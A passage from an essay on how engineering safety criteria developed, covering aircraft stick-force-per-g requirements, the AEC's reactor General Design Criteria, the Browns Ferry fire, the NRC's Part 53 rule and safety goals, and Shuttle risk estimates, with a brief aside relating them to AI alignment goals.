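The last limit keeps the pilot from overloading the aircraft. A fighter with an allowable load of 9 g can add 8 g to the 1 g of level flight, so its stick force must be at least 30/8, or about 4 lb per g. The designer therefore has to choose a value between 4 and 6 lb per g. At 2 lb per g, a pull of only 16 lb would load the structure to its limit, which could easily happen by accident in a fight.

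To change the figure, a designer can treat it as roughly the product of three quantities:

stick force per g ≈ (elevator angle per g) × (air load on the elevator's hinge per degree) × (stick force per unit of hinge load)

Moving the centre of gravity forward increases the elevator angle needed for each g, and so increases the stick force. Extending part of the elevator ahead of its hinge reduces the hinge load, because air pressure on that part helps turn the elevator. Changing the linkage between stick and elevator changes the stick force needed for a given hinge load. A designer can also add a bobweight, which pulls the stick forward harder as g rises and so adds a fixed amount of force per g.

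These changes have side effects. Too much area ahead of the hinge, for example, weakens the damping of a quick oscillation that Gilruth's first requirement limits. The centre of gravity also moves with fuel and cargo, and the limits apply throughout its permitted range. A fighter's stick forces must not become too heavy with the centre of gravity fully forward, or too light with it fully aft. The 1922 handbook had given designers a range for the centre of gravity, and now they could work out how wide the range could be within the handling limits.

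Engineers also had to predict an airplane's figures before its first flight, so that the criteria could guide its design. A NACA report, *Wind-Tunnel Procedure for Determination of Critical Stability and Control Characteristics of Airplanes*, sets out the model tests and calculations for making these predictions. Stick force per g is a good design criterion partly because it doesn't specify how the force is produced. Where powered controls keep the air loads from reaching the pilot's hand, designers use devices that supply the force artificially. *Stick and Feel Systems* (1997) reviews such devices.

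It is harder to show that the numbers made designs better than they would otherwise have been. Gilruth took them from aircraft that pilots already liked, and he required only what existing design methods could achieve. Phillips, who took part in the work, recalls that wartime tests found the ailerons of several fighters too heavy at high speed, and that NACA worked closely with manufacturers on such details. His account is evidence that measurement led to changes. Air combat would have pushed the manufacturers to improve the ailerons anyway, though perhaps they would have known less about how much improvement was enough.

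### What the vague goal contributed

For about two decades, the goal of good handling guided research but not design, because it gave designers no specific task and an inspector could not have checked whether an aircraft met it. Researchers could still use it to judge their own measures. Pilots liked some unstable aircraft, and because the goal was that pilots should be able to fly well, this was evidence that the theorists were measuring the wrong thing. If the goal had been "aircraft must be stable", those aircraft would have counted as failures.

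It is unclear how much credit the goal deserves. Vincenti's Invention & Technology article describes a scattered community groping towards agreement without a plan, and nobody produced a draft with numbers until a particular airliner prompted one. The Stinson trial came nineteen years after NACA's advice of 1918. Longer flights and larger aircraft might have led to the same research if nobody had written the goal down.

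The research also depended on favourable conditions, beginning with a supply of different aircraft that other people had paid for. NACA and the Navy tried fitting a series of different tails to a single Brewster bomber instead. According to Phillips, each one took so long to build and install that the aircraft became obsolete, and the last report came out in 1946. He concludes that testing many existing designs taught the engineers far more. Engineers can't make that kind of comparison when a technology has only two or three working examples.

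The tests were short enough to repeat. The Stinson trial took about 20 hours of flying, including a quarter lost to problems with the new force recorder, and Soulé expected the next aircraft to need about 10 hours over two weeks. A wrong number in the draft therefore did little harm. If each test took years, engineers might have to build to a wrong number long before they could correct it.

Researchers also had judges who could recognise good handling before anyone could define it, and who agreed often enough to reveal a pattern. AI alignment goals still lack an agreed measure, and may also lack such judges where a system's work is beyond what people can assess. Even in aviation, good judges did not always lead to a numerical requirement. After detailed stall tests of a North American trainer, NACA's engineers could draw no simple conclusion and never published the report. Gilruth required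 the stall warning to be "unmistakable" but gave no figure.

Finally, most bad handling was survivable. A pilot whose aircraft had a heavy stick or a sluggish roll usually had a tiring flight, then landed, described what was wrong and gave the aircraft a poor rating. Some pilots died in aircraft that handled badly, but each crash was small enough that aviation could continue and engineers could learn from it. Developers of a new technology may not be able to recover and learn from its failures in this way.

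## Design criteria for nuclear reactors

Reactor engineers had few working reactors to compare, unlike NACA's engineers with their sixteen aircraft, and nobody wanted to learn from a series of severe accidents. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) therefore wrote criteria for reactors that were still being designed. It issued a draft of 27 criteria in November 1965 and another of 70 in July 1967. In 1971 it adopted a final set of 55, the General Design Criteria, which are still part of US regulations.

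### Why the regulator wanted criteria

Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, describes how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had two jobs that conflicted, because Congress had told it both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. In the 1960s, orders for reactors boomed unexpectedly. The AEC appointed a seven-member panel to study how it licensed reactors and how it might streamline the process. According to the AEC's *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR 50* (1967), one of the panel's main recommendations was to develop design criteria, which the staff had already begun to do.

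The panel especially wanted criteria for the first of the two licensing stages. A utility applied for a construction permit with only a preliminary design, and for an operating licence once it had a detailed one. There was little hardware to judge at the first stage, so the AEC asked the applicant to commit to properties the finished plant would have. The applicant wrote its own "principal design criteria", using the general criteria as a guide, and the AEC made them part of the permit. Before granting an operating licence, the AEC would check that the plant met these criteria or that the applicant had justified any changes.

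Twenty-two groups and individuals commented on the 1965 draft, among them Westinghouse, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the governor of New Jersey and Admiral Rickover of the naval reactor programme. None objected to having criteria, but they disagreed about how specific the criteria should be. Some wanted the AEC to state only objectives, while others wanted more detail than the draft gave.

### Functions without mechanisms

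Most of the criteria state something a reactor must be able to do and let the designer choose how. Browns Ferry, a plant in Alabama with three boiling-water reactors, shows how one builder made those choices. An appendix to its safety report, *Conformance to AEC Proposed General Design Criteria*, compares the plant with the 1967 draft of the criteria.

| What the 1967 draft required | What Browns Ferry had |
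|---|---|
| At least two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, preferably working on different principles | Movable control rods, and a standby system that uses liquid to shut the reactor down |
| Protection systems that fail into a safe or tolerable state | Two channels, one of which trips if any of its inputs fails; a trip in both starts the protective action |
| A containment structure that survives a large break in the cooling system | A drywell and pressure-suppression chamber for each reactor, inside a reactor building |

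The criterion in the second row uses the same idea as the lift brake that needs power to release. Designers could meet this criterion with quite different circuits.

Some criteria ruled out whole designs. The 1967 draft required that the "overall power coefficient" not be positive in the range where the reactor produces power, so that when the power rises, the resulting changes in the core do not, on balance, raise it further. Physicists can calculate the coefficient and check each other's calculations, and a design with a positive one fails however good its other equipment is. Other criteria were much harder to check. The draft required the pipes and vessels that hold the coolant to have "an exceedingly low probability of gross rupture", but it gave no figure for that probability.

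### The single-failure criterion

A reactor's safety system must still be able to perform its safety function after any single failure. The Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, the notice that adopted the final set, defines a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function. If one occurrence causes several failures, they count as a single failure.

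To apply the criterion, an engineer supposes that an accident has happened, disables one component on paper, and checks whether the rest of the system can still handle the accident. The engineer repeats this for each component, one at a time. Suppose a reactor needs 1,000 gallons of cooling water a minute. A single pump of that capacity fails the check, and so do two half-sized pumps. Two full-sized pumps pass, as do three half-sized ones, provided they don't all depend on one power supply, since losing it would be a single occurrence that stopped every pump.

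Because the criterion contains no probabilities, an outsider can check a design without failure statistics. But it can lead to choosing the less reliable of two designs. Two pumps that each fail once in 100 demands satisfy it, and if their failures are independent, both will fail about once in 10,000 demands. A single pump that fails once in a million demands does not satisfy it, although it is 100 times as reliable as the pair. One argument for the criterion is that few manufacturers could prove such a low failure rate, while anyone can check that a design has two pumps.

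The AEC knew the criterion was unfinished. It distinguished active components, such as a pump that has to start, from passive ones, such as a pipe that only has to stay intact. Designers of electrical systems had to assume that passive components could fail too, but the AEC had not decided when designers of fluid systems must do so.

The AEC had also not settled how to deal with "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements", or common-cause failures. The definition already covered these failures and applicants had to consider them, but the AEC gave no method for finding their causes.

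### Whether the criteria led design

The Atomic Energy Commission's own papers suggest that its design criteria mostly recorded what it was already doing. Its staff described the 1965 draft as largely a statement of principles they had previously used to evaluate applications. In its 1967 proposal, the commission said that the criteria "would not add any new requirements" and would only describe the existing ones more clearly.

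In the final notice, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) explained that it had left out some important matters because its staff had not yet developed specific requirements for them and applied those requirements uniformly in licensing. A requirement therefore generally had to become routine before it could become a criterion. The AEC also narrowed the scope from the 1967 draft, which it had offered as guidance for all power reactors. The final criteria were minimum requirements for water-cooled plants similar to those it had already permitted.

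The drafts did go beyond existing practice in places, to judge by the complaints. A later staff paper, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*, lists the main objections and what the staff did about each. (The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975.)

| Clause in the 1967 draft | Objection | What the staff did |
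|---|---|---|
| Two independent emergency cooling systems | Two are unnecessary | Accepted one system with enough redundancy |
| Steel at least 60 or 120°F above the temperature at which it turns brittle, depending on the load | Too specific | Deleted the numbers |
| Offsite power supply must survive a single failure | Impractical; drop all mention of offsite power | Dropped the single-failure condition but kept offsite power |
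| Containment designed on the assumption that emergency cooling fails | Inconsistent, because the containment depends on the cooling | Required a margin for cooling that works poorly |

Industry's objections are some evidence that these four clauses would have changed designs. The staff softened all four, and was sometimes right to. *Conformance to AEC Proposed General Design Criteria* points out that the first draft of the clause on brittle steel treated thin sections as if they were thick. Browns Ferry's designers used a rule that varied with thickness, which they argued gave more uniform protection. Like NACA's 40-second limit on the slow pitching oscillation, the draft clause applied one value where the right value varied.

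There is also a little evidence that the drafts influenced purchases before becoming law. According to the same appendix, the builders of Browns Ferry Units 1 and 2 used the 27 criteria as a guide when they ordered materials for the reactor's cooling system. The appendix does not record what they would have ordered otherwise. The criteria seem to have spread the AEC's existing practice to every applicant and to have pushed design beyond it only slightly. A utility new to nuclear power could still learn a good deal from them before starting its design.

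### Emergency cooling: from "abundant" to 2,200°F

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive material in the fuel goes on decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, this heat can destroy the core. The 1967 draft therefore required "abundant emergency core cooling" for breaks of every size, including a complete break of the largest pipe with water pouring from both ends. It also required designers to limit the reaction between steam and the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, to "negligible amounts".

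The final criterion kept the words "abundant" and "negligible", which were too vague for an engineer to use in choosing the size of a pump, and the AEC soon had to define them. In 1970 and 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor, and most of the water escaped through the break without cooling the core. The model was too small to prove that a full-sized system would fail, but the results cast doubt on the calculations used for reactors already under construction. The AEC issued interim limits in June 1971 and opened public hearings on them in January 1972.

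The hearings continued into 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, challenged the calculations, and some specialists from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they shared its doubts. At the end of 1973 the AEC replaced the interim limits with a permanent rule, 10 CFR 50.46. It requires the operator to calculate what would happen after a break and show that:

- the cladding gets no hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C);
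- oxidation consumes no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point;
- the reaction with steam produces no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would result if all the cladding around the fuel reacted;
- the core keeps a shape that water can cool;
- cooling continues for as long as the fuel needs it.

The first two limits protect the cladding, which contains zirconium. Zirconium reacts with steam faster as it gets hotter, and the reaction releases more heat. Cladding that has absorbed too much oxygen becomes brittle and may shatter when cold emergency water reaches it. The third limit replaced the word "negligible" with a figure of 1%.

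These numbers let a designer work out what hardware a reactor needed. If the calculated temperature was too high, the designer could install larger pumps, make them start sooner, or reduce the power that each foot of fuel rod produced, for example by running the reactor at lower power or dividing the fuel among more, thinner rods. The general criterion had not given designers this kind of guidance, which came several years later and only after tests and a long public argument.

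The limits apply to a calculated temperature because measuring the real one would require breaking the main pipe of a working reactor. The AEC therefore also specified much of the calculation, in a separate appendix. For instance, the operator had to assume 20% more decay heat than the standard estimate of the time. These pessimistic assumptions were meant to cover what the researchers didn't know, so the 2,200°F limit is of little use without them.

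Some people still dispute whether temperature and oxidation are the right quantities to limit. According to an NRC summary republished by FR Tracker, one petitioner asked the agency to abolish both limits and instead limit the share of fuel rods that burst to 1% after a small break and 10% after a large one, and cited German practice. PRIA's *NRC Says No to Nuclear Cooling Rule Changes, Keeps Status Quo* (2025) reports that the NRC rejected the petition in July 2025. A year later the agency proposed its own changes to the emergency cooling criteria, which NRC slides list as part of a package on more highly enriched fuel.

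### Fire at Browns Ferry

The 1967 draft of the fire criterion required designers to minimise the probability of fires and their effects on safety, and to use noncombustible and fire-resistant materials "whenever practical". The final version added a requirement for fire detection and firefighting equipment of "appropriate capacity and capability". Neither version specified how far apart to run the cables of two systems meant to back each other up.

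*Conformance to AEC Proposed General Design Criteria* states that Browns Ferry met the fire criterion "through the use of noncombustible and fire-resistant materials throughout the plant", and that the designers had separated the circuits of the protection systems so that no single event could defeat them. The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, reached these conclusions when it was applying for its operating licences. It wrote that each unit "conforms with the intent" of the criteria, based on its own interpretation of that intent.

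On 22 March 1975, workers at the plant were looking for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. One of them held a candle near an opening to see whether the draught would move the flame, and the candle set fire to the polyurethane foam that sealed the gap. The fire spread along the cables and burned for about seven hours. It damaged some 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency core cooling systems of Unit 1. The operators kept the core covered with water using pumps intended for other purposes, and nobody was killed.

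The criteria already prohibited the weakness that the fire revealed. A fire started by one candle had disabled several systems, and the AEC's definition counted that as a single failure. But engineers checking for single failures usually went through the components one at a time, asking what would happen if this pump or that valve stopped. Pumps that looked independent on such a list could have cables that ran close together. As with the A320's two signs of landing at Warsaw, the connection didn't appear in the failure statistics of either part.

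It is harder to say whether the owner's statement was false. The foam was combustible, so "throughout the plant" was plainly too strong. But the criterion required noncombustible materials only where practical, and a designer could have argued that a flexible seal needed foam. A regulator who wanted to reject that argument would have had no measurement to cite.

In 1980 the NRC supplied the measurements in Appendix R, a set of fire rules for plants that were already operating. Where two sets of equipment for shutting down the reactor shared a fire area, the operator generally had to protect the cables in one of three ways:

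- a barrier between them that could resist fire for three hours;
- at least 20 feet of horizontal space with nothing combustible in it, together with fire detectors and automatic suppression;
- a one-hour barrier around one set, with detectors and automatic suppression.

An inspector can check a distance of 20 feet with a tape measure, and a designer of a new plant can allow for it from the first drawing. Owners of finished plants found it harder to comply because their cables were already in place, and the NRC granted many exemptions. The distance also does not depend on what might burn, so 20 feet may be more than enough in a bare concrete room and too little beside a large quantity of oil.

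Since 2004 the NRC has let operators choose a performance-based alternative, based on the National Fire Protection Association's standard NFPA 805. The operator uses fire models and risk estimates to show that the reactor would remain safe after a fire in any part of the plant. This lets the operator spend more of its money on the rooms that matter most, but a reviewer must judge a model instead of measuring a distance.

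Fire protection rules went from a general criterion to exact distances, and then became partly general again. Because of the experience gained in between, an operator who uses the newer method has to look for the kind of connection between safety systems that the candle fire at Browns Ferry exposed.

### Reactors without water

The final criteria describe a water-cooled reactor. They refer to loss-of-coolant accidents, replacing lost coolant and a boundary that holds coolant under pressure. Water reactors run at high pressure, so a broken pipe empties them quickly and fills the containment with steam. They therefore need an emergency supply of water and a strong containment.

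Other designs have different dangers. Liquid sodium can cool a reactor at close to atmospheric pressure, so leaking coolant does not flash into steam, but sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. Some gas-cooled reactors use fuel particles whose coatings hold in radioactive material, and their designers expect the core to survive a loss of gas pressure. For such a reactor, an "essentially leaktight" containment building may add cost without much benefit. Taken literally, the criteria could require spending on hazards a reactor does not have and omit its actual ones.

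The AEC had foreseen some of this. It expected advanced designs to need additional or different criteria, and it offered the final set only as guidance for them. But designers had to justify each departure from a criterion. In 2012 the NRC admitted to Congress that the "specific and prescriptive aspects" of its rules were focused on the existing water-cooled plants, according to the agency's *Part 53* page.

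The NRC first responded by adapting the criteria. In 2018 it published Regulatory Guide 1.232, which contains one set for advanced reactors in general, another for sodium-cooled fast reactors and a third for a type of gas-cooled reactor. For the gas-cooled type, it replaced the leaktight building with a "functional containment", which the NRC describes as one or more barriers that together effectively limit the movement of radioactive material. The new criterion is more general. It keeps the goal of containing radioactive material but allows designers to meet it without a leaktight building.

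### Part 53

Even with translation, the NRC still had to write a new set of design criteria for each family of reactors. In the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, Congress ordered the agency to write a more general licensing framework that would cover any reactor technology. An NRC draft had two tracks, one of them close to the traditional approach for water reactors, but the final rule has only one. The NRC counted 915 comments on the version it proposed in October 2024 (NRC response to public comments, 2026). The final rule, known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026 (NRC, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, 2026). Applicants can use it or the older licensing routes (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

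Part 53 changes who writes the design criteria. Under eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements* (2026), which reproduces the rule's engineering clauses, an applicant works roughly as follows:

1. It identifies the events that could threaten the plant, using an assessment of risk.
2. It provides design features that keep the plant's safety functions working during those events.
3. It defines "functional design criteria" for each feature that matters to safety, based on what that feature contributes to the overall safety limits.
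4. It demonstrates by analysis, tests, a prototype, operating experience or some combination that each feature meets its criteria.

This approach resembles van Lamsweerde's tree of goals. The regulator sets the top-level goals, and the applicant has to work out the subgoals and justify them. The designer of a sodium reactor can write criteria about sodium fires and leave out those about steam. However, the regulator's staff have to judge whether each applicant's subgoals are sufficient, instead of comparing every plant with the same list.

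Applicants under Part 53 no longer have to satisfy the single-failure criterion. The NRC argues that the criterion does not account for how much a component matters to risk, as the example of the two cheap pumps and the one excellent pump shows. The agency relies instead on risk assessment, several layers of protection and monitoring of equipment performance. That could produce better designs where the failure data are good. For a new kind of reactor with little operating history, the data will be poor, and there is a stronger case for a simple rule that requires designers to assume any component can fail.

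Part 53 keeps the old fire criterion almost word for word, including "wherever practical". But a separate clause now requires an analysis showing that a fire or explosion in any area of the plant would not prevent equipment from fulfilling the safety functions. If Browns Ferry's designers had done that analysis carefully, they would have had to check which cables ran through the area where the candle was lit. The clause sets no separation distance or fire rating, so it can apply to any type of reactor.

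Only some of the highest-level safety criteria are numerical. For the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand, section 53.210 of the rule sets a radiation dose limit of 25 rem. For other events, eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (2026) gives no number. The applicant must use "comprehensive risk metrics" and meet objectives that the NRC finds acceptable. An earlier draft contained numerical limits derived from the NRC's safety goals. According to an NRC document, the agency deleted these limits because it meant the goals to apply to reactors generally, not to individual plants.

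The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises the rule for having no clear definition of "safe enough", which gives applicants flexibility but also leaves them uncertain. The institute wants a rule based more fully on performance, not a return to the old criteria. The missing definition is a real difficulty, because an applicant can derive its functional criteria correctly only if it knows what level of safety those criteria must together achieve.

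In July 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* also proposed to let applicants depart from the older General Design Criteria without formal exemptions. It would remove criterion 28's requirement to analyse accidents in which a control rod shoots out of the core or drops from it, and let applicants propose a different accident. This is one of the places where the criteria name a mechanism, and a reactor with a different control system may have no such accident.

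The proposal responds to a May 2025 executive order that required the NRC to revise its rules wholesale, so it reflects political pressure for faster licensing as well as engineering experience. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the agency does not want to "force fit new technologies" into unsuitable frameworks. He expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

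No plant built under Part 53 can have operated yet, so there is no evidence of how well criteria written by applicants will guide design. Some evidence may come from smaller reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports an October 2026 rule that lets applicants use results from demonstration reactors run under federal energy and military programmes. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026), NRC staff followed the rule in November with guidance meant to provide "a roadmap to NRC requirements" for these applicants.

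## Numerical risk targets for reactors and crewed spacecraft

The NRC has had figures for how safe a reactor should be since 1986, but it has never made them binding.

The NRC developed the figures in response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when part of a reactor's core melted. A presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry both told the agency to explain its safety philosophy more clearly. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) traces what followed. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews the agency's work, proposed trial figures in 1980. The NRC held two workshops, tested a policy for two years from 1983, and issued the final version in August 1986.

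### From a phrase to a frequency

The policy has two qualitative goals. One is that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants. The other is that the risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

The Commission chose 0.1% as the numerical value for "significant". For an average person living within a mile of the plant's boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The Commission thought this low enough that neighbours would have no special reason to worry. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

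*Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) reproduces the NRC staff's calculation of risk limits. The staff took the yearly risk of accidental death as 5 in 10,000 and the yearly risk of fatal cancer as 2 in 1,000. They multiplied each by 0.001 to get limits of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer.

The staff then worked backwards from a death to the accident that might cause it. For a single type of accident,

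individual risk = frequency of the accident × chance that it kills a given person nearby

Dividing the permitted risk by the chance of death gives the highest acceptable frequency. The staff took the chances of death from a detailed risk study of the Surry plant in Virginia.

| Step | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from other causes | 5 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% of that risk | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
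| Chance of death after a very bad release | 3 in 100 | 4 in 1,000 |
| Highest acceptable frequency | 1 in 60,000 a year | 1 in 2,000 a year |
| Target after rounding down | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |

The target in the cancer column is for core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the core. The target in the other column is for large early release frequency, which counts only accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can get away. A plant that just meets the core damage target will also meet the release target if no more than one core-damage accident in ten leads to such a release:

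1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

The rounding leaves some margin below the risk limits. A large early release once in 100,000 years, with a 3% chance of killing a given neighbour, gives a yearly risk of 3 in 10 million, against the 5 in 10 million allowed. For cancer, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of core damage times a risk of 4 in 1,000 per accident gives 4 in 10 million, a fifth of the limit. The cancer calculation also assumes that every core-damage accident breaches the containment, which is very pessimistic for a water-cooled reactor.

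White, who wrote the paper for a group that promotes advanced reactors, objects that the staff used one bad accident to represent all accidents. The accident used to derive the cancer figure contributed only 0.2% of Surry's actual cancer risk. The prompt-death risks he lists for Surry total about 1.6 in 100 million a year, about one-thirtieth of the limit. The targets would also differ for a plant with a different containment or nearby population.

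The core damage target was less of a deduction than its derivation suggests. In 1980, the advisory committee proposed 1 in 10,000 as a goal for large-scale fuel melting. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, proposed the same figure in 1981 for a different reason. It wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than once in several decades across all the reactors it expected the country to have. The Surry calculation later showed that the figure people already favoured was strict enough to protect health.

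The background risks have also changed. According to White, the accidental death rate rose to 6.8 in 10,000 by 2022, largely because of drug overdoses, while the cancer death rate fell to 1.4 in 1,000. The NRC has kept its original limits. Recalculating them from the new rates would allow reactors to pose a greater risk of prompt death because more Americans were dying of overdoses.

### Why engineers use the stand-ins

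To compare a plant with the health goals, analysts estimate how often equipment failures and human errors would damage the core, then how much radioactive material would escape from the containment, and finally where the wind would carry it, who would be there and what dose they would receive. The last estimate depends on weather, roads and evacuation plans, none of which a pump designer controls.

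Calculating core damage frequency requires only the first stage. An engineer can add a pump to the model, recalculate the frequency and see whether the pump is worthwhile. Large early release frequency also requires the second stage, and a containment designer can use that frequency to make the same kind of comparison. The stand-ins are also less uncertain. Callan (1997), then the NRC's top staff official, notes in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective* that the highly variable physical processes after a core melts do not affect the core damage figure.

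The NRC took several years to find a workable measure to use in place of releases. The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define "large". The staff first proposed defining it as any release that could kill someone off the site. The Commission asked for a definition that did not depend on the site. After trying again, the staff concluded in 1993 that with a limit of one in a million, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the Commission let them stop working on one.

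In the meantime, General Electric had to show that its new boiling-water reactor met this target. According to the NRC history, the company chose a dose threshold that it considered much less than a large release, without trying to define a large release itself, so that a design that met the threshold would satisfy the target under any eventual definition.

In 1995 the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, proposed a better measure, the large *early* release. It defined this by the size of the leak and how soon the leak began, so that analysts could decide which accidents in their models counted. The NRC adopted the idea in its own words and set the frequency at 1 in 100,000, close to what the health goal implied. The Commission had picked a number for the large release before deciding what to measure, but this time the definition came first, and the measure is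 still in use.

### Goals and not limits

The NRC uses the stand-ins mainly to judge changes. When its staff propose a new requirement for existing plants, they estimate how far it would reduce core damage frequency, and a reduction of 1 in 10,000 or more clearly counts as substantial. When an operator asks to change a plant that already exceeds either target, the staff expect the change not to raise the risk.

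A plant does not have to meet these targets to hold a licence. By law, it must provide "adequate protection" of the public, and the NRC presumes that it does so if it complies with the regulations. The safety goals are meant to define how safe is safe enough, and so how far the agency should go in asking for improvements beyond that minimum. In 1990 the Commission wrote that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) quotes the Commission's June 2000 instruction to its staff to state in the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits.

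In the NRC's *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000), a record of the commissioners' votes, then-chairman Richard Meserve gave a practical reason not to treat a core damage frequency as a limit. Small changes in assumptions can shift the number, he wrote, so people may be tempted to "tweak" their models to comply. Suppose an analyst calculates 1.1 in 10,000 for a plant. Adding a backup generator would bring the figure below the target, but so would assuming that operators respond slightly better in an emergency. Changing the assumption costs nothing, and a reviewer may find the new one hard to disprove.

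The 1983 trial policy had included the core damage target of 1 in 10,000, but the 1986 version dropped it and only stated an intention to prevent severe core damage. The advisory committee later asked for the figure to become a fundamental goal alongside the two on health. Callan's arguments for this were that the public might understand a goal about melted cores more easily than one about fractions of cancer risk, and that the goal would commit the NRC to preventing such accidents even if they hurt nobody outside the plant.

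However, the core damage goal is stricter than the health goals, so some plants once considered "safe enough" for their neighbours would no longer qualify. Without a matching goal for containment, it could also encourage designers to neglect containment, because a plant that rarely damaged its core could meet the health goals even with poor containment.

In 2000 the commissioners voted three to two against a weaker proposal, which would have made the statement about preventing core damage a goal without attaching a number to it. Commissioner Diaz thought it would clarify little and spoil the parallel between the qualitative goals and the health figures. Meserve voted in favour but opposed making the number a goal. A year later the Commission declined to issue a modest revision its staff had drafted, and the policy still reads as it did in 1986.

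### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The accident at Three Mile Island led to the health goals, yet it barely counts against them. The containment held, little radioactive material escaped and nobody died of radiation, but the reactor was wrecked and the American nuclear industry suffered for decades. Core damage frequency was clearly a better measure than the health goals of whether plants were being run well enough.

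A larger omission is that neither health goal covers the loss of towns evacuated after an accident. Three reactor cores melted at Fukushima in Japan after a tsunami in 2011, and more than 100,000 people left their homes. Nobody died promptly from radiation, partly because of the evacuation. A plant could therefore meet the goal for prompt deaths if the surrounding towns were evacuated in time.

NRC staff knew about this gap. Callan had pointed to Chernobyl as evidence that contaminated land could be a major harm to society. After Fukushima the staff offered the Commission several options, including work towards a property damage policy modelled on the safety goals. The advisory committee supported exploring such changes, but three members preferred a narrower option, an update of the Commission's guidance on costs and benefits. The Commission chose that option in 2013. The staff had given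 one reason for caution in 2000, when they said the tools for predicting land contamination were weak.

The accident record also provides a rough check on the core damage target. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five had suffered severe core damage: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 2,900 reactor-years, more than three times the American target rate, but it mixes very different designs and regulators, and a single tsunami caused three of the five. At the target rate of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, a fleet of 100 American reactors would average one such accident a century, so the one in 1979 cannot show that American plants miss the target. Establishing from experience alone that they meet it, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, or 300 years for that fleet.

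The case for any particular plant therefore rests on a model. The draft policy that Travers sent to the Commission separates uncertainty about the numbers in a model, such as how often a pump fails, from uncertainty about whether the model describes an event correctly and whether it covers every event that matters. More data on pumps will reduce the first kind. It would not have helped with Fukushima, where the tsunami was more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for.

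The NRC compares its goals with the average of the possible values, which gives some weight to the chance that the risk is high. If analysts are 90% sure that a plant's core damage frequency is 1 in 100,000 but see a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000, the average is about 1.1 in 10,000. The plant misses the target of 1 in 10,000, although its most likely value is ten times better than required. But the average includes only the possibilities that analysts have modeled. The 1986 policy also asked for a statement of how much confidence each result deserved, and Callan reported in 1997 that the staff had not been providing one.

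### Two figures for one Shuttle

NASA had a far larger disagreement about a single vehicle. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. He found, in his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high estimates and managers the low ones. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

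A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 for a mature rocket, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. NASA officials replied that those rockets were unmanned, and they inferred the Shuttle's reliability from how reliable it needed to be, arguing that because it carried people its probability of success had to be very close to 1.

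Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA reassessed the risk using a model based on 30 years of flights. It estimated the risk per flight at about 1 in 10 for the early missions and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵

where *p* is the risk per flight. This comes to about 1 in 4,000 for the managers' figure, 22% for the engineers' and 93% for the retrospective one. A single accident was enough to make the managers' figure very hard to believe, but it could not separate the other two. The retrospective estimate also benefits from hindsight, since its analysts knew about the booster seals that destroyed Challenger and the foam that fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. If they were right, even the engineers had been too optimistic by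 a factor of ten, probably because some of the hazards were not yet on anyone's list.

### One in 270

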